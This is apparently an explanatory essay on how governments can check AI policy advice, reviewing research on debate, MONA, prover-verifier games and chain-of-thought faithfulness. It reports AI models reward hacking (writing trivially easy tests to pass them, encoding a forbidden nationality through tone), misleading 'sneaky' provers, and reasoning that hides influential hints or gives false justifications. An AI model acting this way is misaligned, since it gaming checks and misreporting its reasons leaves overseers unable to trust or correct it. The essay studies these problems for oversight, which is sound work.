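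The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. The judge never mistakes the outcome of a completed line, and one debater wins exactly when the other loses. Irving and colleagues add that debaters must not be able to falsify the evidence they reveal. They describe the theorem as an analogy and leave experiments to test whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" in front of a human judge.

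*AI Safety via Debate* reports a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when the debaters took turns choosing them. But the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time. A cabinet that stages a debate should therefore make the adviser commit to a recommendation, and to the conditions that would change it, before the critic speaks.

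### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't tell which.

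Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also appeared in earlier experiments. The adviser might defend the delay with 200 steps that all have to be true, when exactly one is false. A critic that has to challenge one step and can only guess will pick a true one 99.5 per cent of the time, and the adviser will seem to have won. The critic could object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

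An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), removed the assumption that an honest debater has unrealistic computing power. Under its rules, the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which for the sanctions game would again mean something like the 900 lines.

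The 2025 proposal keeps debates short by changing the critic's job. The adviser, or "prover", breaks its claim into a few smaller ones. The critic, or "estimator", gives the probability that each is true, without having to identify the false one. The adviser must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. In an obfuscated argument, the critic can spread its doubt over all the smaller claims. Since the adviser doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

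Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic can counter a dishonest adviser in this way without needing much more computing power. To ensure that an honest adviser can also win, they require its argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. Suppose a sanctions plan works only if all eight of the target's neighbours enforce it. Then ρ is 8, and a 5 per cent doubt about each neighbour could add up to a 40 per cent doubt about the plan. If all eight are expected to enforce it but any five would be enough, ρ is only 2.

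The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable when training an AI system, but a government that rejects a true argument for closing schools in an epidemic isn't necessarily safer. The paper's bound on the critic's work also grows about eightfold with each extra claim at a given stage. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well people or current AI systems could follow the procedure.

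### How judges do in practice

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that earlier experiments with simpler debates gave mixed results. In work published in 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges who answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The benefit shrank when the judges had the same information as the debaters. Some of the gain therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages, not from judges reasoning better. Quoted passages would still help an official who has no time to read the file, but would be less useful to one who has read it and can't follow the argument.

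*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, comprising five experiments with 507 participants. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken belief about the subject in general. In the main debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again.

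With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, a single AI expert argued for one of the statements, sometimes a false one, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. This favours debate, but guessing would score 50 per cent, so more than half of the improvement only brought the judges up to chance. A cabinet would want much higher accuracy than 57.6 per cent before relying on the result.

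Two further findings could help a government organise a debate. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right more often, with 74 per cent accuracy. Combining the votes of several people who had read a debate raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, but discussing the debate with other participants afterwards did not improve accuracy. Officials might therefore do better to write down their verdicts separately before they meet.

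Carro and colleagues found it unreliable to use a cheaper AI system as the judge, which governments may be tempted to do to save time. Debate raised the accuracy of one such judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Elasky and colleagues help to explain why the results vary. They had a stronger model propose solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker one judge whether each solution was correct. The judge heard either the proposer's defence alone or a debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. Under the main instructions, adding the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no real difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones.

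The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested its claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to treat the critic's objection as one more opinion. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. A cabinet with little time could therefore commission a single critique of the sanctions advice and have analysts check its specific claims. But there were only five pairings, and a programming critic can often point to an input that makes the program fail, while a critic of sanctions policy can rarely offer anything so decisive. Elasky and colleagues also cite research in which several methods of oversight, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

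Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and padding moved their verdicts towards the side that used them, though the experimenters had kept only debates in which the devices had already influenced an AI judge.

### Where policy departs from the game

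A real target state could respond to sanctions with something outside the game's 30 listed replies, such as releasing a prisoner whose case matters to voters in one of the allied countries. A debate can therefore show at most that this particular critic found no damaging reply. The strength of that evidence depends on the critic's ability, which a government could measure by planting known flaws in old policy papers and counting how many the critic finds.

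The most damaging reply may also be unlikely. In Go, a player wants to make the move that hurts the opponent most, but a state under sanctions has other aims. Closing its ports might hurt the cabinet badly but ruin the state itself. A judge who sees only the most damaging reply might reject a plan that would almost certainly succeed. To prevent this, the critic should have to estimate how likely its replies are, and the adviser should be able to dispute those estimates.

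A subtler problem is that a dishonest debater can describe a future in which every step is plausible but the whole sequence is very unlikely. If a story has five steps and each has a 60 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole has only about an 8 per cent chance of coming true. Irving and colleagues leave open how a debate should deal with this. They also note that a strong case may consist of many weak pieces of evidence, so refuting one piece settles little. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, and that opponents attack a weak one only if the stated confidence is too high. However, they admit that people often find arguments about probability hard to judge.

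Some premises never reach the judge in a form anyone can test. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Secret intelligence can raise the same problem. If the adviser relies on an intercepted call, the judge needs clearance to read the transcript and may still have to trust the agency that translated it.

Tacit knowledge is harder still to check, because the person or system that has it may be unable to put it into words. An ambassador who has watched a coalition for ten years may be right that its junior partner is bluffing, and an AI system that has learned from thousands of negotiations may detect the same thing, but both may lack an argument that a judge could follow step by step. The judge then has little to rely on except the adviser's record. Technical language is less of an obstacle, because a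 judge can often see that a conclusion follows from agreed premises without understanding every term in them.

Finally, the judge in the formula has to decide whether a line leaves the cabinet "better off", and ministers who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many jobs at home to risk. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims without a definite truth value from their theory. A debate can still help ministers see which losses they are accepting, but they can't treat the verdict as proof of which of them is right.

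Most recommendations combine several kinds of claim, and officials can check a recommendation only as far as they can check the claims it depends on. The table applies this to claims that might appear in the sanctions advice.

| Kind of claim | Example | What officials can do | How far they can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | The second allied vote is in week five | Look it up in the parliamentary calendar | Almost completely |
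| Calculation | Three countries together supply 75 per cent of the target's machine parts | Add up the shares in the customs tables | Completely, if the tables are right |
| Something exists | There is a package that costs exporters less than £200 million | Cost the package that the adviser names | As far as they trust the cost estimates |
| Nothing exists | No reply by the target would leave the cabinet worse off | Ask an able critic to find one | One example refutes it, but no search of an open list proves it |
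| Forecast | Both allied votes will pass | Test the grounds, and count how often similar forecasts came true | Partly beforehand, and fully once the votes take place |
| Effect of a choice | Waiting makes the target more likely to back down | Compare earlier cases and argue about the differences | Weakly, because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to |
| Secret premise | An intercepted call shows that the target is short of parts | Have a cleared official read the transcript | Partly, and only by a few people |
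| Tacit judgement | The coalition's junior partner is bluffing | Look at the adviser's record on similar judgements | Only indirectly |
| Value judgement | The pressure on the target is worth 2,000 jobs at home | Establish who would bear the cost, then decide | They can check the facts behind it, but ministers have to choose |

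## How much quality is lost when advice must be checkable

A government that acts only on checkable advice can lose quality in three ways. Ministers may discard a good option because nobody can explain why it is good. Developers may make the adviser less accurate when they train it to be clear. The chance to act may also pass while officials are checking the advice.

Suppose the adviser's best sanctions package is a list of 23 obscure products, chosen because of several hundred small links between factories that no analyst could trace in time. The cabinet adopts the six-week delay instead because officials can check the case for it. If the list would have put 100 units of pressure on the target and the delay puts on 90, requiring checkable advice has reduced the pressure by 10 units. The loss is the gap between the best option and the best one officials can check, so it is small whenever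 a checkable option is nearly as good as the best.

### Options that nobody can explain

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training AI systems that deliberately gives up good strategies that an overseer cannot check. Developers often train systems by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Normally the system learns to choose each step partly for the scores it will lead to later. AlphaGo learned in this way to play strategies that baffled experts, such as move 37. But a system can also learn a long plan that earns a high score for reasons its designers would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. An overseer may be unable to tell the two kinds of plan apart, because both look strange.

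The difference between ordinary training and MONA lies in what the system learns to maximise at each step:

- ordinary training: the reward for this step + the rewards expected from later steps
- MONA: the reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

Under MONA, the overseer estimates how useful a step will be without seeing what it led to. A sanctions adviser trained this way would be rewarded for proposing a delay if officials judged in advance that waiting would help, but would get no extra reward if the target later gave in. It could still make long plans, but it would have no incentive to learn plans that make no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, which is close to Ought's process supervision.

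In one test, a language model wrote ten checks for a piece of software and then wrote the software, which had to pass them. Its score depended on whether the checks were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy checks and pass them. It scored higher than the model trained with MONA, but its software did worse on a separate set of thorough checks. A government that chose between the two models by their scores would have picked the worse one.

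Another test used invented loan applications. The right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. After ordinary training, it avoided mentioning nationality but described applicants of the wrong nationality in a more doubtful tone, then rejected them because of that tone. After training with MONA, it did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality. It was less accurate only because it had stopped using information that the lender had forbidden. Some of the accuracy that a government loses by demanding clear reasons may also have come from information that the system should not have used.

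These tests had only two steps each and used a fairly small model. In the software test, Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. They accept that a system trained with MONA would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to learn a move like AlphaGo's, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems and would rather improve how those are monitored. They think MONA may be worth the loss in quality later, when systems are much more capable than their overseers and nobody can measure results well. MONA also doesn't prevent deception within a single step, so an adviser could still learn to win approval with one misleading memo.

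### Teaching experts what a system has found

Some options that seem inexplicable may only be unfamiliar, in which case experts could learn to understand them. The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by training only on games against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could still detect many human chess concepts in its network. An opaque system may therefore use more of the same concepts as human experts than its workings suggest.

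In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for ideas that people didn't already have. They looked for patterns behind its plans and kept those that were absent from human games and that another AI program could learn. They then tried to teach these ideas to four chess grandmasters.

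Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of positions, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. According to the 2023 draft by Schut and colleagues, their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. In total, they solved about 13 of 52 positions before studying AlphaZero's moves and about 24 of 52 afterwards.

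In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing, and only then moved the bishop to that square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, so that in one line of play White could give up its queen and still come out ahead. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained what the pawn's advance had changed. A player who can explain that can judge the plan instead of taking it on trust.

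But the sample was small, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set of positions may have been easier. The grandmasters still missed more than half of them, and one appeared not to learn an idea about giving up material for space. Sometimes they mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, much as ministers might understand a strange recommendation and still reject it. Schut and colleagues also discarded ideas that another program couldn't learn, so their study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas can't be taught.

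AlphaZero gave the grandmasters no reasons. They had to work the reasons out from examples, which they could do because they were among the best players in the world and a program can supply as many positions as they need. A foreign ministry would have few past sanctions packages to learn from, but a government could use this method for repeated tasks, such as spotting suspicious customs declarations.

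For some tasks, a government could get checkable advice with little loss of quality by using a model simple enough to read. If a few well-measured factors largely determine next week's hospital admissions, a short formula might predict admissions about as well as an opaque network. Diane Coyle's point that complex models generally perform better need not hold for every task. A health ministry can test this by building both kinds of model and comparing their predictions for weeks not used to build either one.

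### The legibility tax

A simple formula can't write policy advice, so the job usually takes a language model. Training a language model to explain its answers more clearly may make it less accurate. The legibility tax is the accuracy a system loses when developers train it to give answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this tax at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, and they credit the term to a 2022 article by their co-author Jan Leike.

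They used two language models and a large set of school mathematics problems. One model, the prover, wrote solutions. The other, the verifier, had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training, and judged whether the solutions were right. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier practised telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. In its helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In its misleading role, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky", it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
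3. The new solutions, including the misleading ones, went into the verifier's practice material for the next round.

The aim was a helpful prover whose correct solutions the verifier would accept, and a verifier that wrong solutions couldn't fool. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that in the first round the misleading prover gave 9 times 5 as 36. By the third round its mistake was less obvious. It multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then continued correctly to reach 75.

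For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and were eventually almost unreadable. They then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on this prover's solutions as on solutions from before the training. With the helpful prover, people stayed as accurate as before the training and became faster as the rounds went on.

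The helpful prover traded accuracy for this clarity, improving only half as much as the prover trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60 per cent of problems, compared with 80 per cent for the other prover. If advice on sanctions suffered so large a loss, officials would have to be very good at catching mistakes to make up for it.

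The size of the loss may depend on how capable the checker is. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't get better at resisting misleading solutions, and the prover's own solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have fixed both problems. But a government that trained its AI adviser to satisfy the least expert person in the ministry might lose a lot of accuracy for little benefit.

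Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the tax, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A mathematician usually works on scrap paper before writing out a clean proof. The time limit also makes unclear solutions look worse than they would in a ministry, where analysts might have three days to check them.

In other respects, school mathematics is too favourable a test. Every problem has a known answer, which the training needs, and a short explanation that most adults can follow. Questions about sanctions have no known answers to train on. Kirchner and colleagues also accept that their method suits only subjects that people can explain in words.

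The training also produces a model that is good at misleading people. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, the misleading prover's later solutions were harder for the ten participants to judge than its earlier ones. The researchers warn that the pilot may be flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month and could have become tired or more practised.

### One model to solve and another to explain

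Kim and Lee tried the mathematician's method. They first trained one model, the solver, solely for correct answers. Then they left it unchanged and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier would accept. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, so making the explanation clearer could hardly make the answer worse. As in the earlier experiment, they also trained the verifier on arguments for wrong answers, which a misleading version of the translator produced.

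The legibility tax almost disappeared. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A single model that had to solve and explain at once, trained in much the same way as Kirchner's, was right only 22.3 per cent of the time.

Part of this gap may have arisen because the single model had no space for rough working before it wrote its explanation, which Kim and Lee note could have been another main reason for its poor results. They also used small models from 2023 and 2024, and the solver got only 9.6 per cent of the problems right before training.

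The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody tested whether human readers could check the translated solutions, although Kim and Lee noticed that the solutions became shorter and better organised. They showed that a system can keep its accuracy while a second model explains its answers, but they did not measure how much the explanations help people catch wrong answers.

The main worry is the solver's wrong answers. The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the problems, and the translator had to keep its answer anyway. Kim and Lee point out in their proof that in these cases both versions of the translator end up trying to get a wrong answer past the verifier. A government that used this method could therefore receive a persuasive justification for a mistake, just as it could if the cabinet told officials to write the case for whatever the system chose.

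Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which happened 99.8 per cent of the time. This standard is much weaker than the usual meaning of the word, because a translation can reach the solver's answer through completely different reasoning.

### Whether better models are harder to follow

These experiments trained models to be clear, but most developers train mainly for right answers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined how easy the resulting models are to follow. They collected more than 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 publicly available models, on questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of an American law school entrance test.

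The researchers measured how useful the reasoning was by giving two much weaker models longer and longer portions of it and counting how often those models then reached the right answer. They used only questions that all 12 models had answered correctly, so the stronger models couldn't score badly just by being wrong.

More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the tendency was weak. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 means that the two always move in opposite directions and 0 means that they are unrelated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly but came eleventh of the 12 for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 came first and third for usefulness and were also among the four most accurate, each answering 70 per cent correctly. A government therefore doesn't necessarily have to choose an inaccurate model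 to get reasoning it can follow.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether pieces of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning from models that had scored well for usefulness. Usefulness scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the accuracy of the alarms, whether the mistakes were natural or planted. In science, the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough science to recognise a false statement. Likewise, an official can't tell from clear reasoning whether the customs figures are right.

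The study compared existing models, so it can't show that making a model's reasoning more useful would make its mistakes easier to catch. The readers were small AI models instead of people. Roytburg and colleagues also had to leave out the leading commercial models, because their developers show users only summaries of the reasoning. A cabinet that relies on one of those models wouldn't see the full reasoning either.

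The study suggests that accuracy and clarity may conflict partly because developers haven't tried to avoid it. Some developers train models using reward models, which score the models' answers. The three reward models in the study gave almost no credit for reasoning that weaker models could use. Demand from governments for checkable advice might therefore lower the legibility tax, the quality lost by making advice checkable.

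### The time that checking takes

An official might find each step of longer reasoning easier to follow but still need more time to read it all. In the same study, longer reasoning was generally more useful to the weaker models. Gemma-3-12B's reasoning averaged 686 tokens (words or parts of words) and ranked seventh for usefulness, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 and ranked second.

Training for clarity can save some of this time, as it did for the people who judged the helpful prover's solutions. A government would then accept less accurate advice so that officials could check it faster. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does. If ministers can announce sanctions on Thursday as easily as on Monday, the main cost of three days of checking is the analysts' pay. But in an epidemic where infections double every four days, they would grow by about 68 per cent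 during those three days.

Checking an adviser in advance saves the most time on advice that recurs in a similar form, such as weekly epidemic forecasts, and much less on advice about a new dispute with a foreign state.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

These experiments covered mathematics, programming, invented loan applications, examinations and chess rather than policy advice, so a cabinet might not lose the same share of good advice. A government could get a rough figure by having a system make 400 forecasts about parliamentary votes without giving reasons, and then 400 similar ones with reasons that analysts could test. If the system was right 360 times without reasons and 320 times with them, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. This test would measure the loss of accuracy only for forecasts.

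Until someone takes such measurements, a simple model can at least show which numbers matter. All the numbers below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

Suppose opaque advice is right 90 per cent of the time and checkable advice is right 80 per cent of the time. Ministers always follow the opaque advice, but officials check the checkable advice first. They catch 60 per cent of the bad advice and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good. Acting on good advice gains 1, acting on bad advice loses *L*, and doing nothing gives 0. If *L* is 7, one bad decision cancels the gains from seven good ones.

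On average, following opaque advice is worth

0.9 − 0.1*L*.

With checkable advice, ministers act on 95 per cent of the good advice and 40 per cent of the bad, so it is worth

(0.8 × 0.95) − (0.2 × 0.4)*L* = 0.76 − 0.08*L*.

Opaque advice gives the best results when *L* is below 7, and checkable advice when *L* is between 7 and 9.5. Above 9.5, doing nothing is better.

Checkable advice is better only in a surprisingly narrow range, because checking barely makes up for the legibility tax. About 90.5 per cent of the checkable advice that officials accept is right, compared with 90 per cent of opaque advice. A smaller tax would change this result a lot, as the table shows by varying only the accuracy of the checkable advice.

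| Checkable advice that is right | Accepted advice that is right | Opaque advice is best when *L* is | Checkable advice is best when *L* is | Doing nothing is best when *L* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.5% | below 7 | 7 to 9.5 | above 9.5 |
| 85% | 93.1% | below 2.3 | 2.3 to 13.5 | above 13.5 |
| 90% | 95.5% | below 0.75 | 0.75 to 21.4 | above 21.4 |

The bottom row shows what a separate translator would offer, with no legibility tax, if Kim and Lee's result held for policy and officials could catch 60 per cent of the mistakes in the translated advice. In that case, the checkability rule would be the best policy for most serious decisions. A government therefore has good reason to spend money on reducing the tax before settling for opaque or much weaker advice.

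The result also depends on how good officials are at checking. With the original numbers, if they catch half of the bad advice or less, checkable advice is worse than opaque advice however large *L* is. If they catch 55 per cent, checkable advice beats opaque advice only when mistakes are so harmful that doing nothing is better than either. Officials have to catch about 58 per cent before checkable advice is the best option for some values of *L*. With the accuracy reported for school mathematics, 80 per cent for the opaque system and 60 for the checkable one, they would have to catch about 64 per cent.

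The rule is harder to defend once the time ministers spend checking is counted. If the time lost to each check is worth even 0.04, or 4 per cent of the gain from a good decision, the range between 7 and 9.5 disappears. The example also assumes that ministers cannot filter opaque advice. If they could catch some of its mistakes, for instance by asking a second system, opaque advice would do better than it does in the example.

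Doing nothing may also cause harm, since in the sanctions case it means announcing the package on Monday. If that harm were 0.2, checkable advice would be best when *L* was between about 8.6 and 11.6. Ministers would then need to have more at risk before checking was worthwhile, because officials would do some damage each time they wrongly rejected good advice.

The example counts only results, not the value of being able to explain a decision to parliament or find out later which premise was wrong. Someone who values those things could accept checkable advice at a lower *L*. The example also treats *L* as a known number, but ministers deciding on sanctions might think a mistake would do anywhere from three to fifteen times as much harm as a success would do good. With the first row's numbers, each of the three policies is best somewhere in that range.

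## Whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones

The reasons a language model gives for its advice are often only part of what produced that advice. A government that accepts less accurate advice in return for reasons may assume they were the whole basis for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought, and people readily treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 analysis, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make a model interpretable.

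The written steps help produce the answer, because each becomes part of the input for the next, but they leave out most of the calculation. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* reports that researchers at Bar-Ilan University compare the process to someone solving a problem at a blackboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can write only one word before each lapse. The words guide her to a solution, but they don't record what she was thinking in between.

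### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran the original experiment on whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. According to TecnoAndroid, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the right answer was always A, and this pattern influenced the models' later answers. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A, might choose Sydney and cite the city's fame without mentioning the pattern.

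In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

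Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also depended on the hint, but model size made little difference.

| What the model was told | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
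| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

An AI system advising a cabinet may well know what it recommended last month or what the prime minister thinks. Those influences resemble the two that the models acknowledged least, the earlier conversation and the professor's opinion.

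The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young used an AI judge to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Counting almost any mention of the professor instead raised the rate for that hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. So the models usually mentioned the professor, but often didn't treat his opinion as a reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1's score of 74.8 per cent in Young's test doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit, his judge was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed.

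Officials are more likely to read the final answer than the reasoning before it. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Some developers show summaries instead of the full reasoning, and these can also remove doubts and corrections and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

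### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any short account of a model's large calculation has to leave things out. If a model doesn't mention a hint, its stated reasoning may be incomplete without being false. To test this, they had three small models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it reached about 90 per cent for one model, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was in attached data or in marks beside the answer, repeating the question barely raised the chance of a mention.

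Even the 90 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds. A model would reach it across 16 explanations if each had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint. A minister usually reads one memo, and in that case would have only a 13 per cent chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could influence the written steps, and through them the answer, without being mentioned in those steps. In a sanctions memo, the prime minister's known preference might lead the adviser to write at length about the allied votes and hardly at all about leaks. The memo's steps would have helped produce the recommendation, but ministers couldn't tell why the adviser had chosen those steps.

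METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is more optimistic about what written reasoning reveals. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it gave models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues needed working out, such as a riddle in an email. METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its steps nor mentioning the clue. Another AI system that read the reasoning detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others.

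Written reasoning should therefore reveal much about complicated work, such as comparing eight start dates for the sanctions. It is less likely to reveal a simple habit, such as recommending delay whenever a document mentions a pending vote, because the model can follow it without writing anything down. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar result from a test called MonitorBench, in which influences that mainly affected the final answer were harder to detect than those that shaped the earlier steps.

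Results for one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic says the written reasoning of its model Opus 4.8 reflects the model's later behaviour well, though Anthropic is assessing its own product. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose whether the conditions for monitoring still hold, including whether their models still need written reasoning for complex tasks. A government could ask for these disclosures before buying an AI system to advise it.

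Faithful reasoning is also of little use to a reader who can't judge it. Li and colleagues gave a panel of AI judges computer code, a model's analysis of the code's security, and the correct answer. The panel still marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

### Forecasts and reports of sources

Multiple-choice questions are very different from policy advice, but some tests come closer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a small model that forecasts events from news articles. They removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. In 460 cases, removing the article changed the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23 per cent), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated answers to the same question.

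If one of those articles had been a false report about an allied vote, an official who compared the two sets of reasoning would have seen no sign that the forecast depended on it. But the researchers averaged only three forecasts for each version, so some of the 460 shifts may have been due to chance.

The model was much more likely to acknowledge using false articles that the researchers added. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81 per cent of 489 questions, and adopted it without mention on only 2.5 per cent. Its stated reasons were therefore mostly faithful in these cases, but it accepted almost any plausible article, which is worrying in a system that gives advice.

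Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of the model answer immediately, without written reasoning. On 67 per cent of questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, with much the same confidence. Reasoning made it only about two percentage points more accurate. These results are consistent with the model choosing an answer first and then writing reasons for it, like a minister who decides on instinct and has officials write the supporting paper afterwards. They don't prove that the reasoning was false, since an experienced diplomat may also see the right answer at once and then work out why.

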